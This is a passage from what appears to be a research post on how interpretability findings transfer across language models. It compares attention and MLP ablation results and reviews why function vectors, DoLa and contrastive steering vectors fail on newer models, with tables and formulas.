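| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |

When the researchers corrupted attention layers, Qwen resembled Llama, and GPT-2 XL depended most on attention. When they switched off whole modules instead, Qwen was the exception. They trust the second test more because information can bypass a corrupted attention layer.

This design can't rule out training length as the cause, though there is a little evidence against it. DeepSeek had trained several Qwen and Llama models further on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, and these mostly kept the pattern of the model they started from. However, such training is brief compared with pretraining, and one of the Qwen-based models gave inconsistent results. A better test would be to switch off attention and MLP layers in the GPT-2 replicas and Pythia at several checkpoints, with facts sorted by how often they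 occur in the training text. If early attention became more important with more exposures to a fact, the difference between GPT-2 and Qwen might be due more to training than to architecture.

### Steering methods that stopped working

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations or its layers' predictions while it runs. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models. The methods had worked on a few older models, such as GPT-J and the first Llama, but they failed on many newer ones, which is the same problem seen with findings from GPT-2.

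One method uses function vectors. A researcher shows a model several examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and averages the outputs of the attention heads that matter most for it. The sum $v$ of these averages then replaces the examples. The researcher adds it to the residual stream $h$ at one layer while the model handles a prompt without examples:

$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$$

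With the original settings, the vector recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that five examples give in only 20% of model and task combinations. An extensive search over layers, numbers of heads and the strength $\lambda$ raised this to 52%. In GPT-J, about ten heads had been enough. For capitals in Mistral 7B, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model.

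Another method, DoLa, relies on the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an earlier layer to see what the model would predict there. DoLa favours tokens whose probability has grown between an earlier layer $P$ and the last layer $L$, by scoring each candidate token $x$ as

$$\log \frac{q_L(x)}{q_P(x)}.$$

The idea is that facts enter the prediction gradually in later layers. The next table shows the probability four models assigned to the true answers in a test of common misconceptions.

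| Model | Training tokens | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.3 trillion | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 0.49 | 0.49 |

DoLa also did not improve Mistral 7B or OLMo 7B, and it made Qwen 2 7B worse. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' depth, number of heads, type of attention, activation function, vocabulary and context length, and found no pattern that explained where steering fails. They speculate that the number of training tokens and the quality and style of the data may matter.

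The table fits that suggestion, since only the two models with the least training benefited. The 7B versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 have nearly the same architecture, so architecture is unlikely to explain DoLa's failure on Llama 2. However, Meta changed the data as well as doubling the context length and the number of training tokens, and the data could be responsible instead of the training length. On a second test, identifying the correct continuation of a news text, DoLa raised Llama 1's accuracy from 58 to 63% but lowered Pythia's from 51 to 48%, so its benefit for Pythia is doubtful.

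OLMo's checkpoints provide evidence against training length as the explanation for DoLa's failures. DoLa can't help much if true and false answers both gain probability suddenly in the same late layer, and Da Silva and colleagues saw this pattern in most models. OLMo 7B already showed it after 100 billion tokens, a third of Pythia's total, and the final stage of training made no significant difference to it. The pattern therefore doesn't require very long training. Da Silva and colleagues caution that one model can't settle the matter, and they examined the layers' predictions in these checkpoints rather than how well DoLa worked. Running DoLa on the checkpoints of both OLMo and Pythia would be a stronger test.

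In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) compared several models using a different steering method, which adds a vector derived from contrasting examples. They concluded that how well steering works depends mostly on the dataset. Success also varied widely between inputs for the same concept. A steering result that seems to fail on a newer model could therefore also fail on GPT-2 with other concepts or prompts.
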